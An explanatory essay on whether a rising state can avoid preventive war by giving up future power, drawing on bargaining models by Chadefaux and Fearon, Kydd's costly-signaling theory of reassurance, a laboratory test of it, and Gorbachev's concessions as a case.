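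A weaker state may be rising or declining, and scholars disagree about which Japan was when it attacked the United States in 1941. Monteiro and Debs treat it as weak but rising. Japan had grown for decades, but the political scientist Dale Copeland, whose account Levy cites, argues that its leaders expected economic and military decline because trade restrictions would cut them off from resources they badly needed. The attack can therefore support Organski if one measures past growth, or the preventive theory if one measures expected power.

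Monteiro and Debs also explain why a state that does expect to rise might fight. If a dominant state can restrict a weaker state's access to trade and raw materials, and cannot commit to stop, the weaker state invests too little because it would not keep the full benefit. This makes peace wasteful. If peace would waste more than the two sides would lose in a war, they will fight. In this account, the dominant state's advantage causes the war, rather than a shift in power, so the dominant state would have to give something up to prevent it.

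Graham Allison examined 16 cases over five centuries in which a rising power challenged an established one, and found that 12 ended in war. This does not settle whether states fight over expected shifts in power, because the count does not show which side attacked or why. It also includes only cases in which there was a challenge, so we cannot use it to estimate how often shifts in power lead to war in general.

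Some large shifts in power did not lead to war. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to stop them from acquiring nuclear weapons. In 1936 Britain and France did not respond with force when Germany sent troops into the Rhineland. Levy's research with Norrin Ripsman suggests that British leaders expected Germany's advantage to be temporary. Scott Silverstone argues that they feared a preventive war would not solve their security problem and would leave an unstable and illegitimate order. States have also used force without going to war, so a study that counts only wars would miss cases such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007.

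### Germany in 1914 and Iraq in 2003

According to Levy, German military leaders in 1914 were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come. But they worried that by 1917, when Russia would have finished its army reforms and modernized its railways, Germany might no longer be able to win a war against Russia and France together. Comparing Germany with Russia alone would therefore understate the threat from the Franco-Russian alliance.

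Levy agrees with the historian Fritz Fischer that German leaders wanted a war to stop Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilize first. This could shift the blame for the war to Russia and win support at home. If Fischer is right, a researcher who looked only at who mobilized first would miss Germany's motive.

The United States in 2003 had little reason to fear losing a war to Iraq, then or later. The shift that mattered was that Iraq might acquire nuclear weapons, which would have threatened American allies more directly than the United States itself. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, trace the war to the suspicion that Iraq was secretly arming. Levy notes that American leaders used the public's fear of an Iraqi bomb as a main argument for the war. This is good evidence that the fear could win support for a war, but weaker evidence that it motivated the leaders themselves.

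The two cases call for different remedies. Russia was building real railways and could in principle have slowed construction or limited the forces that would use them. Iraq had no nuclear program to give up, so it could have reduced the danger only by convincing the United States of that. An offer to dismantle one might have looked like proof that it existed.

### The shifts that never happen

Monteiro and Debs call large, rapid shifts caused by economic growth "exceedingly rare". Large shifts of any kind might be rare because the threat of attack deters states from arming, so their rarity does not necessarily mean that preventive war is a minor danger.

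Suppose ten states could each arm fast enough to provoke a war, but eight hold back because they see the risk. The data would then contain two rapid shifts in power and at most two wars. The other eight states would appear peaceful, with little change in power, like states that never had a chance to arm.

The two states that went ahead would also be a misleading sample. If they armed because they knew their rivals would not dare to attack, rapid shifts will look safer than they are. Rapid shifts will look more dangerous than they are if these states were so hostile that war was likely anyway. Adding more countries or years does not fix this, because the same kinds of states would still be missing.

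Concessions also hide the danger of a shift in power. The political scientists Kim and Morrow argue that when everyone can see a shift coming, other states will grant the rising party's demands as it grows, so grievances do not build up into a major war. A historian who finds a large shift followed by peace therefore can't conclude that the shift was harmless, since the peace may have depended on the concessions.

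Experiments avoid the problem because players cannot refuse the shift in power that the experimenter imposes. But for the same reason, we cannot use the 57% rate of fighting in Nanjing to estimate how often states fight when they can slow their own rise or refuse to arm. Outside the laboratory, the best evidence would come from shifts that neither side chose, such as the sudden loss of a foreign patron, and from records of governments that considered arming and decided against it. Without such records, we could not distinguish a rising party that avoided war by giving up some of its future power from one that had never been a threat.

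## Can a rising party prevent war by giving up some of its future power?

In the two-year example, D attacks because R's chance of winning will rise from 0.3 to 0.8, and R's promises cannot reassure D. But R may be able to change how much it could later take by force.

Suppose R limits its growth so that its chance of winning next year is only 0.6. A war next year would then be worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to D, so R will have to offer D that much. If R also hands over the whole prize this year, D gets 1.3 in total, which is what it expects from attacking now, so it has no reason to attack. R gets nothing this year and 0.7 next year, which is 0.2 more than the 0.5 it would get from war.

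Even if R is as greedy as ever next year, it would still give D the 0.3, because D would otherwise fight for it. The deal requires only that the limit on R's power still holds then.

R also does not have to stop growing. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the divisions, and D has 14. R has 6 this year and could have 56 next year. R could limit its chance of winning next year to 0.6 by stopping at 21 divisions, which is more than three times its present army, or by building all 56 and giving 14 to D, which would leave R with 42 and D with 28.

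### Why every equilibrium is peaceful

Chadefaux turns this idea into a general result. In his model, a rising party and a declining party divide a territory in each of two periods. If they can bargain only over territory, a large enough shift in power leads to war, as in the example. He then adds a stock of resources, such as troops and weapons, which have no value in themselves but determine each party's chance of winning a war in the next period. That chance varies continuously with the party's share of the resources, from 0 if it has none to 1 if it has all of them. The rising party proposes a division of both the territory and the resources, and the declining party either accepts the whole proposal or goes to war.

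The proof works backward from the last period, when there is no later power to bargain over. As usual, war is then wasteful and some division suits both parties. If the rising party makes an offer in the first period that leads to war, it could do better by proposing a freeze, which divides the territory according to each side's present chance of winning and leaves the resources as they are.

In the example, a freeze gives D 0.7 this year. R's chance stays at 0.3, so D gets 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 next year, for a total of 1.3, and accepts. R gets 0.3 this year and 0.4 next year, which is again 0.2 better than war. R's best choice is therefore never an offer that leads to war, so war does not occur in any equilibrium. The size of the expected shift does not matter, because a freeze cancels a large shift as completely as a small one. The proof also holds if the parties dislike risk and discount the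 future at different rates.

The freeze is only one of the deals that R could propose. Each row below gives D a total of 1.3.

| R's chance of winning next year | D's share this year | D's share next year | R's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

R can keep more of its future power if it gives up more of the prize today. To keep more than 0.6, it would have to give up more than the whole prize. R's total is the same in every row because R makes the offers and so keeps everything saved by avoiding war.

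Chadefaux concludes that a shift in power between two parties cannot by itself explain war. If they fight, something must have made bargaining over power impossible or not worthwhile. He applies the same reasoning to pre-emptive wars, which may be rare because states pull back troops or create demilitarized zones before anyone is tempted to strike first. But such wars would also be rare if the temptation to strike first were usually weak.

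The result depends heavily on how the model treats growth. In the model, the parties directly set the next period's division of resources, so neither side grows unless both agree. A real rising party may be growing for reasons it cannot control, such as a young population, and would have to offset that growth with cuts elsewhere. Chadefaux's theorem applies if the party can offset all of this growth without losing anything else.

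### When the prize is itself a source of power

A party can scrap a cannon without losing anything it enjoys in peacetime, but land, money and people are valuable in peacetime and also help to win wars. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, so states that want to limit a weapon may also have to restrict something useful to civilians. Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbors.

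*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) studies the extreme case, in which two states bargain only over territory, and the territory each holds determines its chance of winning a war in the next period. Each period, one state announces a new division, and the other accepts it or fights. In this model of piecemeal concessions, the states stay at peace unless a small piece of land makes the odds of winning jump. Otherwise, the state announcing the division can always demand so little that the other values a period of peace more than the strength it loses.

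If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, the demand in each period is c(1 − δ)², where c is the weaker bargainer's cost of war. With δ = 0.9 and a war that costs a full year's prize, the weaker bargainer loses one percentage point of the territory every year. If the land had no military value, it would give up ten points at once and then nothing more. It resists large demands because conceding land would make it weaker. Even so, starting from an equal division, it would disappear in about fifty years without a war.

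An agreement that prevents war can therefore still end with one party eliminated, depending on how much military strength territory provides. In the same example, if each extra percentage point of territory raises the chance of winning by only half a percentage point, the demands stop once the stronger bargainer holds 70%. If each point of territory adds more than a point to the chance of winning, the state that starts out larger will usually absorb the smaller one almost completely.

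Fearon assumed that both states care equally about the future. Chadefaux shows that they may fight if one cares more than the other, and his dissertation, *Negotiating Power* (2009), gives an example. The rising party starts with a quarter of the territory. Its chance of winning a war is always the square root of its share, so it starts with an even chance. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The rising party cares only about the first of two periods, while the declining party cares equally about both.

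The rising party expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from a war, so it will not accept less than 40% of the territory. But with 40%, its chance of winning would rise to about 63%. The declining party would then get 0.6 in the first period and about 0.27 in the second, or about 0.87 in total. It expects 0.9 from fighting at once, so it goes to war.

The declining party would have given the rising party up to 38% of the land. A rising party that cared equally about both periods would have accepted anything above about 28%, because the land would also strengthen it later. This rising party places no value on being stronger later, so it demands more land now.

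They could have avoided the war if land and power had been separate. The rising party could have taken its 40% and kept its chance of winning at 50%, which would have given the declining party 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. Impatience therefore does not cause war in Chadefaux's main model, where an impatient party can keep more of the prize today and give up more power, as in the last row of the table. Impatience causes war only when giving up power also means giving up what the party wants now.

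Chadefaux suggests that a rising democracy and a declining autocracy would be the most dangerous pair, because elected leaders are probably less patient. He admits this is hard to test, since nobody can observe patience directly. In the dissertation he also argues that frequent renegotiation would prevent these wars by breaking one large concession into many small ones. He supports this argument with a diagram rather than a proof, and leaves it out of the later article.

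### Weapons that come in one piece

A rising party may have to choose between too much power and too little. Chadefaux gives the example of a state's first nuclear weapon, which it either has or does not have. Such a choice does not have to cause a war. If R's chance of winning a war next year will be 0.8 with the weapon and 0.3 without it, R can agree to a freeze and forgo the weapon.

The danger arises if R would decline without the weapon. Suppose the two sides have eleven yearly prizes to divide and each has an even chance of winning a war this year. R's army is falling behind, so from next year its chance of winning will be 40% without a nuclear weapon and 70% with one. A war this year would be worth 11 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 5.4 to each side.

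If R builds the weapon, D can get at most 1 this year and 10 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 2.9 afterwards, for a total of 3.9, so D attacks. If R does not build it, R can get at most 1 this year and 4.1 afterwards, even if it makes every offer, for a total of 5.1, so R attacks. Both sides would have accepted a 50% chance of winning a later war, but that would take only a third of the weapon's effect, and R must build the whole weapon or none of it.

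The two sides could still reach 50% by adjusting something else. R could build the weapon and disband part of its army, or it could give up the weapon while D disbanded some divisions. In his dissertation, Chadefaux thought that indivisible capabilities were hard to find in practice, since states can reduce both the number and the force of their warheads. This argument works better for a large arsenal than for a first weapon, because even one small warhead may change what a rival dares to do.

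Fearon finds that if territory can change hands only in parcels of a fixed size, a sufficiently patient party will fight rather than give up one parcel, however small, because the loss would weaken it in every later negotiation. The costs of war do not deter it, because if it gives way, its opponent will later offer it only what it could expect from war after subtracting those costs.

War then breaks out if the other party would rather fight than keep the present division. If the two parties are about equally efficient at turning land into military power, this happens when their landholdings are moderately unequal. When the holdings are roughly equal or extremely unequal, neither side has enough to gain from a war, and the border stays where it is.

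### Strength that a party cannot hand over

A government can scrap its missiles, but its engineers will still know how to build them. Training, morale and experience are just as hard to give up. Chadefaux thinks this is less of a problem than it seems, because such strengths matter mostly in combination with material ones. He notes that Luxembourg has advanced technology but will never rival Russia in military power.

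He suggests treating power as M^a × I^(1−a), where M is material capabilities, I is immaterial ones, and a is the weight given to the material ones. If M is zero, so is power. A party whose knowledge is growing can therefore offset that growth by cutting its forces. With a = 0.5, it can offset a doubling of its knowledge by halving its forces.

The formula is less reassuring when knowledge matters more. With a = 0.1, a party whose knowledge doubles must cut its forces to 1/512 of their size to keep its power unchanged. This is possible in theory, but the party would have almost no forces left to use against anyone else, and it would still have the knowledge it needs to rebuild them.

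### Losses against a third party

Most rising parties have more than one rival. Chadefaux models three parties in a row, where the middle one bargains over one territory with each neighbor. The neighbors don't deal with each other, and no party can form an alliance. Territory is also the source of military power, so giving territory to one neighbor weakens the middle party against the other.

Suppose R has to bargain next year with a third party, T, over a separate prize. If R avoids war by giving D the whole of this year's prize, it will have no more land than if it had fought D and lost. In either case, its chance of beating T will be 40%. If it fights D and wins, the extra land will raise that chance to 80%. R has a 30% chance of beating D, so fighting gives it an average chance of 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52% against T, which is 12 percentage points higher than if it makes the deal.

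R saves 0.2 by keeping the peace with D. If the prize it shares with T is worth 1, R loses only 0.12 of that prize through the deal, so the deal is still worth making. If that prize is worth 2, R loses 0.24 and is better off fighting D. The same is true if R has two neighbors like T and shares a prize worth 1 with each. In both cases, R would start a war with D even though it could have satisfied D and knows exactly how strong everyone is.

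In his dissertation, Chadefaux adds that the difficulty depends on whether a party can weaken itself against one rival without weakening itself against the others, not on the number of rivals. Iran, for example, could limit its long-range missiles without losing much power over its close neighbors. If R has forces that are useful only against D, it can give those up, and the two-party result holds again. It is much harder to weaken an army against only one rival if that army can march in any direction.

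Chadefaux calls his assumptions unrealistic, and the most important of them is that states cannot form alliances. An ally might protect R from T while R reduced its forces. But D would then have to consider whether that ally might also help R fight D.

### Leaders who refuse and leaders who leave

So far R has been a single actor that wants the best total for itself, but a leader may have reasons to keep power even when the country would be better off giving it up. Weapons and territory can have religious or ideological value, and a leader who gives them up may suffer personally for it. Chadefaux cites the 1930 attempt to assassinate Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, who had signed a naval agreement that many in the army and on the political right considered treason. In the two-year example, the deal is worth only 0.2 more to R than war, so a leader who sees the political danger as a loss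 greater than 0.2 will choose war.

A leader who accepts a limit may be replaced by one who rejects it. Suppose D thinks there is an even chance that a new government in R will scrap the limit in time to reach 0.8 next year. D will get 0.3 if the limit of 0.6 survives and 0.1 if it does not, or 0.2 on average. Even if D also gets the whole prize this year, that is not enough to stop it from attacking. R would have to lower the limit to 0.4, which would give D 0.5 if the limit survived and 0.3 on average. If D thinks a reversal is more than 75% likely, R's present government cannot prevent an attack even by disarming completely.

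D's doubts therefore make R give up more power, even if R's current leaders are sincere. Their successors may also find a stricter limit harder to accept, which would make them more likely to reverse it.

*Incumbents, successors, and crisis bargaining* (Wolford 2012) examines what happens when new leaders can renegotiate the settlements they inherit. If a leader is likely to lose power to someone more willing to fight, and the leader's survival in office depends on the terms of a deal, the other side may make extra concessions to keep that leader in office. If the successor is likely to be less willing to fight, the other side may attack to bring about the change sooner.

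In *Wars of Succession* (2018), Wolford reaches a different conclusion about a peaceful leader with a hawkish successor. He assumes a sufficiently decisive war can produce a settlement that later leaders cannot renegotiate. The foreign state then attacks the peaceful leader, even though it knows the leader wants peace, because a peaceful settlement would not outlast the leader's time in office. A moderate government that offers to limit its power could be attacked for the same reason if everyone expects it to fall.

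Uncertainty caused by leadership transitions or social unrest can also enable rivals to agree on arms control, according to the New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

### What the other side can see

Chadefaux assumes complete information to study shifts in power separately from uncertainty. In his model, the declining party knows exactly which resources the rising party has given up and how much weaker the rising party is as a result. In his dissertation, he notes that being unable to observe disarmament could cause war, but he leaves this for later work.

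This gap is serious because R has a reason to cheat. If D accepts this year's prize in return for a limit of 0.6, and R secretly builds up to 0.8, R will get 0.9 next year instead of 0.7. The suspicion of secret arming that Debs and Monteiro blame for the invasion of Iraq can therefore also ruin an agreement to give up power, even if R means to respect it.

Inspections can show that R is complying, but they can also reveal enough about its forces to threaten its security. For example, an inspector who counts missiles also learns where they are. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this trade-off the main obstacle to arms control.

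In the example, revealing even a little about its defenses could make R refuse inspections. If D learned enough from inspections to raise its chance of winning a war this year from 70% to 80%, attacking would be worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5 to D. R would have to give D 1.5 to keep the peace, which would leave R with 0.5, the same as it expects from fighting without inspections. If the inspections revealed any more, R would rather fight than let the inspectors in.

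Some kinds of power are therefore easier to give up convincingly than others. An inspector can watch a crew break up a battleship without learning much about the rest of the fleet. To confirm that a country has no secret weapons laboratory, the inspector may have to search sites all over it, including military bases. R might do better to offer a visible concession, even if D is more worried about something else. But that concession must be large enough to make up for the power that D cannot check.

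Uncertainty can also make peace easier. *Peaceful Uncertainty* finds that existing models predict too much war because they leave out how unsure states are about their future power. Suppose D thinks that R's chance next year is equally likely to reach 0.8 or to stall at 0.4. D can expect either 0.1 or 0.5 next year, or 0.3 on average. R can keep the peace by handing over this year's prize, without limiting its power.

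D may also not know whether its interests conflict with R's. In the model of *Hedging for Better Bets*, D can respond to this uncertainty with limited containment instead of war. Containment leaves a hostile R with less to gain from pretending to be friendly, so R's cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. This evidence can be enough to dissuade D from a preventive war even when the shift in power is large.

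## Does giving up power make others trust a party?

A party that gives up only part of its power can still use the rest, so others have to judge what it wants. Political scientists treat trust as one party's belief about how likely the other is to prefer returning cooperation to exploiting it. Two parties that would both return cooperation may still arm against each other because neither is sure the other would, which is known as the security dilemma. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) asks how such parties can reassure each other.

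### When cooperation is worth the risk

Suppose two parties each decide whether to cooperate, for example by pulling troops back from a shared border. A trustworthy party likes mutual cooperation best, while an untrustworthy one would rather exploit the other's cooperation.

| Outcome | Value to a trustworthy party | Value to an untrustworthy party |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| It exploits the other | 3 | 5 |
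| Both are hostile | 2 | 2 |
| The other exploits it | 0 | 0 |

An untrustworthy party does better by being hostile, whatever the other party does. A trustworthy party's best choice depends on t, the probability that the other is also trustworthy and will cooperate. Its expected payoff is 4t from cooperating and 3t + 2(1 − t), or 2 + t, from being hostile, so it should cooperate only if t is at least two thirds. If t is 60%, it expects 2.4 from cooperating and 2.6 from being hostile, so it stays hostile even though the other is probably trustworthy.

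Trust on one side is not enough to prevent hostility. If A is certain that B is trustworthy, but B thinks there is only a 50% chance that A is, B will be hostile out of caution. A can predict this, so A will be hostile too. To avoid this outcome, A must change what B believes about A.

Offensive realists, a school of thought in international relations, hold that states can almost never do this and must plan for the worst, which in the example means acting as if t were zero. That is a mistake if t is really 80%, because cooperation is worth 3.2 and hostility only 2.8. But offensive realists could still be right that t is rarely that high.

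### Why waste is not enough

A signal can be expensive and still fail to build trust. Suppose A could win B's cooperation by burning money. If A is trustworthy, B's cooperation raises A's payoff from 2 to 4, so A would burn up to 2. If A is untrustworthy, it would exploit B's cooperation and get 5 instead of 2, so it would burn up to 3. An untrustworthy A would therefore burn any sum that a trustworthy A would. Only an untrustworthy A would burn 2.5, so if B sees A burn that much, it should conclude that A plans to exploit it.

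A concession works better if it reduces A's ability to exploit B. Suppose scrapping its tanks lowers A's payoff by 1, and exploiting B without tanks would be worth only 2. A trustworthy A will scrap them, since it ends up with 4 − 1 = 3 instead of 2. An A that wants conquest, and values peaceful cooperation no more than hostility, will keep them. B can then tell the two apart.

An untrustworthy A with the payoffs in the table would also scrap its tanks, because honest cooperation would still be worth 3 to it. B would therefore learn less about A's intentions, but they would matter less because A could no longer gain by cheating.

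Kydd's general condition for reassurance is that trustworthy parties must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Concessions that expose a party to attack can meet this condition, but they can also deter trustworthy parties from making them. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that cutting forces or giving up strategic territory can leave a peaceful state vulnerable to the state it is trying to reassure, or to a third state. If scrapping the tanks reduced A's security by more than 2, even a trustworthy A would keep them, so B could conclude nothing from A's decision to keep them.

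### Starting with smaller stakes

Kydd's solution is to have the parties play the same game twice, first over something less important. If the stakes of the two rounds are right, a trustworthy party will risk cooperating in the first round, while an untrustworthy one will take what it can get immediately. Each party then cooperates in the second round only if its partner cooperated in the first.

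Suppose each party thinks there is a 40% chance that the other is trustworthy, which is too low for cooperation in a single round. The table shows what a party can expect over both rounds if the others behave as Kydd describes. The stakes are the value of the first round divided by the value of the second.

| First-round stakes | Trustworthy party cooperates first | Trustworthy party is hostile first | Untrustworthy party cooperates first | Untrustworthy party is hostile first |
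|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.60 | 3.20 | 4.00 | 3.60 |
| 0.8 | 4.08 | 3.92 | 4.48 | 4.56 |
| 1.5 | 5.20 | 5.60 | 5.60 | 6.80 |

At first-round stakes of 0.5, an untrustworthy party cooperates in the first round too, because the small sacrifice lets it exploit its partner in the larger second round. At 1.5, even a trustworthy party is afraid to cooperate. Only stakes between 0.75 and 1 completely separate trustworthy parties from untrustworthy ones.

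In his 2005 book on trust, Kydd claims that states that want only security can always find suitable signals, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", but whether they can depends on the payoffs. In the example, no first-round stakes completely separate trustworthy parties from untrustworthy ones if trust starts below two sevenths (about 29%). An untrustworthy party gains 3 by winning its partner's cooperation and a trustworthy one gains only 2, so when trust is very low the untrustworthy party is more willing to take the risk. If both gained the same amount, some stakes would always separate them, although the range would be narrow when trust was low.

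### Would people respond to the signals?

In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model on 321 people at Purdue University, almost all of them undergraduates. A computer paired the players at random and made each trustworthy or untrustworthy. Players knew their own type but not their partner's, only that the chance of a trustworthy partner was one third, one half or two thirds.

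In the second round, a trustworthy player got $1 for mutual cooperation, $0.67 for exploiting the partner, $0.33 for mutual hostility and nothing for being exploited. An untrustworthy player got $1 for exploiting the partner and $0.67 for mutual cooperation, and the other payoffs were the same. Winning the partner's cooperation was therefore worth $0.67 to both types, as Kydd's stronger claim requires. The first round used the same payoffs multiplied by a factor between 0.2 and 2. Between rounds, players learned what their partner had done and earned $0.50 if they correctly guessed the partner's type.

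Cooperative signals were more informative when the stakes were higher. Fewer than 60% of them came from trustworthy players when the first-round stakes factor was 0.2, compared with nearly 85% when it was 2. Players also put more trust in partners who had cooperated at higher stakes. But high stakes discouraged trustworthy players from cooperating, so intermediate stakes worked best, as Kydd predicted.

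The effect was much weaker than he predicted. In 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and initial trust, the model predicts that two trustworthy players will always cooperate in the second round. But averaged over the three levels of trust, the highest cooperation rate was just over 40%, at a factor of 0.6. Even when each player had a two-thirds chance of being trustworthy, the rate peaked at 54%. When the chance was one third, 60–80% of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate at intermediate stakes.

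When cooperating first was the better choice, trustworthy players still refused 43% of the time. For example, with a two-thirds chance of a trustworthy partner and a factor of 0.6, a trustworthy player could expect $0.91 from cooperating first and $0.65 from being hostile. Dislike of risk may explain some of this, but Yoder and Haynes also found a difference in beliefs. Under conditions that favored a trustworthy first move, players who refused to cooperate guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

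They conclude that offensive realism is wrong about how rational states must behave but may describe how some people do behave. Policymakers might judge signals better than students do, and they have far more information than a single move by a stranger, but they also have far more to lose than a dollar. Neither player in the experiment was gaining power, so the results provide little evidence about whether a rising party can reassure a declining one.

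### Gorbachev's concessions

In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to build trust between the superpowers. One side would announce a small concession, carry it out without waiting for an agreement, and invite the other to respond. It would make larger concessions if the other side reciprocated, but always keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate against an attack. Osgood called this graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT.

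Walsh (2007), in *Do States Play Signaling Games?*, notes that psychological theories such as Osgood's have had difficulty explaining which signals people learn from and when. Kydd's model gives a definite answer, which suggests a weakness in GRIT. A first concession small enough to be safe may also be small enough for a hostile state to copy.

Soviet policy under Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, is Kydd's main example. That year Gorbachev proposed an end to nuclear tests and to the deployment of intermediate-range missiles. According to Kydd, this had little effect on American beliefs because it involved little cost or risk. The concessions that followed were more expensive:

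- In December 1987 Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, accepting an American demand to eliminate these missiles altogether. The Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many as the United States.
- In May 1988 Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan, and the last of them left the following February.
- In December 1988 he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops, about a tenth of the total, whatever other countries did. It would also withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, where they were well placed to attack Western Europe.
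- In 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

The missile treaty's uneven terms matter to Yoder's argument that an arms agreement is a credible signal only if it favors the other side, since a hostile state would gladly sign one that improved its own position.

Kydd studied the opinions of American leaders, commentators and newspaper editors, and found that both liberals and conservatives grew more trusting after the costly concessions. President Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, but in Moscow in the spring of 1988 he said he had been talking about "another time, another era". That was six months before Gorbachev announced the troop cuts, so the cuts cannot explain Reagan's change of mind. The cuts also did not immediately win over the next president, George H. W. Bush. Relations slowed down when he took office in January 1989, and improved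 again later that year.

Greater trust also did not guarantee that the United States would give much in return. Walsh compares the American responses on security and economic aid. In 1990 the Bush administration wanted a united Germany to belong to NATO, the Western military alliance. To make this acceptable to Moscow, it offered to consider limits on the German army and persuaded NATO to scrap its nuclear artillery and describe nuclear weapons as a last resort. Leading Democrats in Congress, who could have obstructed this policy, largely supported it.

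American aid to the reforming governments of Eastern Europe was much smaller. Poland got a $100 million fund for private business and $15 million to clean up pollution in Kraków, and Hungary got even less. A Senate committee wanted to give the two countries $1.2 billion over three years, but Bush worried about the budget deficit. He and his national security adviser later called the Polish program embarrassingly small. Both branches of government had seen the same Soviet concessions, so the dispute was mainly about who should pay. A party that gives up power hoping for a reward may therefore be disappointed even if it convinces everyone of its good intentions.

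### Did economic weakness force the cuts?

Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue instead that economic decline drove the Soviet retreat. If the Soviet Union could no longer afford its army and foreign commitments, even a hostile leader might have made many of the same concessions, which would make them weaker evidence of good intentions.

Suppose an American official thinks there is a 40% chance that Gorbachev is trustworthy, and is sure that a trustworthy leader would make the cuts. If a hostile leader would make them only 10% of the time, seeing the cuts should raise the official's trust to 87%. But if economic pressure would lead a hostile leader to make them 60% of the time, the official's trust should rise only to 53%, which is still below the two thirds needed for cooperation in the earlier example.

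Economic weakness can also give a state a reason to reassure its rival. Snyder (1988), writing at the time, argued that Gorbachev's reforms at home required cheaper military policies, a larger role in the world economy and stable relations with the West. Gorbachev and his aides thought the United States was hostile by nature, but they believed that Soviet restraint and concessions could make it less aggressive. On this account, the economy gave them a reason to seek trust, but it would have given a hostile leader the same reason, since he could have used a few calm years to rebuild.

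Economic pressure probably explains some of the concessions better than others. Leaving Afghanistan ended an expensive war, and a smaller army costs less to feed and equip. Destroying missiles that the Soviet Union had already built saved relatively little, so the missile treaty is better evidence of what Gorbachev wanted. Withdrawing the tank divisions made a surprise attack on Western Europe harder, so the United States was safer even if it had misjudged his motives, at least until the Soviet Union could afford to send the divisions back.

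The history fits Kydd's model but supports it only modestly, because the model has several equilibria and can accommodate many patterns of behavior. We also cannot test whether a richer Soviet Union would have acted differently in the 1980s. Scholars disagree about whether the concessions created the trust or depended on it. Greiner's *The INF Treaty in Perspective* argues that the superpowers would never have withdrawn the missiles if Reagan and Gorbachev had not first come to trust one another. If so, something before the treaty must have started to build that trust.

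### Signals from domestic policy

Gorbachev's policies at home may have made others trust the Soviet Union more. In December 1986 he released the physicist Andrei Sakharov, the best-known Soviet dissident, from internal exile. He also let more Soviet Jews emigrate, relaxed censorship and legalized some private business. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, recalled that Sakharov's release impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest skeptics. When Gorbachev met the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, in late 1987, she gave his reforms almost as much weight as the arms talks.

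Recent work on signaling explains why domestic reforms can build trust when arms cuts seem too dangerous. The value of an arms cut depends heavily on what the rival does next, because the rival may exploit a state that disarms alone. Whether a government benefits from freeing a dissident or allowing private business depends mostly on whether it wants these things for its own country. Even a government that deeply distrusts its rival can therefore make large changes at home, without having to find stakes that are neither too high nor too low. These changes may then create enough trust for an arms agreement.

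A domestic policy is informative only if governments that choose it also tend to behave differently abroad. The policy doesn't have to be liberal. When Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, cracked down on communists in 1958, American officials took this as a sign of where he stood in the Cold War, so they became more willing to work with him.

A government's domestic aims are often only loosely related to its foreign aims. Gorbachev expected greater openness to reduce corruption and make the economy more efficient, which a leader with aggressive plans might also have wanted. Freeing Sakharov also did nothing to reduce the Soviet arsenal. If the United States had mistaken the reforms for a sign of peaceful aims, it would have faced a Soviet Union with a better economy and all of its weapons.

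### How mistakes keep distrust alive

Two trustworthy parties can also lose trust in each other when one misreads what the other has done. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025), the parties eventually return to cooperation if everyone sees the same mistaken report. A mistake that the other party doesn't know about can trap them in conflict, and short memories can produce cycles of conflict and peace.

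*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026) builds on the two economists' earlier model. In each period, an older member of one group meets a younger member of the other, and both choose between peace and conflict. The younger member remembers only whether the older one seemed peaceful, and uses that memory to judge the other group when they are older.

Suppose both groups are trustworthy, but a young member of one mistakes a peaceful act for an attack. Years later, that member acts aggressively because they expect another attack. The young member they meet sees real aggression and later acts aggressively too. The conflict continues until somebody mistakes an aggressive act for a peaceful one. If people misread what they see 5% of the time, the conflict lasts 20 meetings on average.

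Gyarmathy and Lukyanov then let the older member send a private message of reassurance, at some loss to itself. A trustworthy member sends the message only if it has a bad memory of the other side, and untrustworthy members send it so often that it is only just persuasive. These messages prevent some conflicts from starting but do not shorten conflicts that have already started.

The effects are larger if a message sometimes becomes public. If everyone sees a reassurance succeed, later generations can come to expect peace permanently, and if everyone sees it fail, they can come to expect conflict permanently. Gorbachev's speech to the United Nations was public from the start, so a hostile American response might have discredited later offers as well. A party that is unsure how its rival will react may do better to approach it privately first.

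### Why a rising party is hard to believe

Gorbachev gave up power while his country was declining. Reassuring a rival is harder for a rising party, which is also the party that most needs to do so if the rival is considering a preventive war. Yoder explains that a weak state has to behave well toward a strong one whatever its intentions, so its good behavior today is little evidence of what it will do when it is stronger. A hostile rising state also has a special reason to behave well, because revealing its aims too early could provoke its rival into stopping its rise.

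In the two-round example with stakes of 0.8, an untrustworthy party expects 4.56 from being hostile at once and 4.48 from cooperating first, so it is hostile at once and reveals that it is untrustworthy. Suppose its power is growing, so that exploiting its partner in the second round will be worth 6 instead of 5. Cooperating first is now worth 4.88, so it waits until the second round to exploit its partner, and in the first round it looks the same as a trustworthy party that cooperates.

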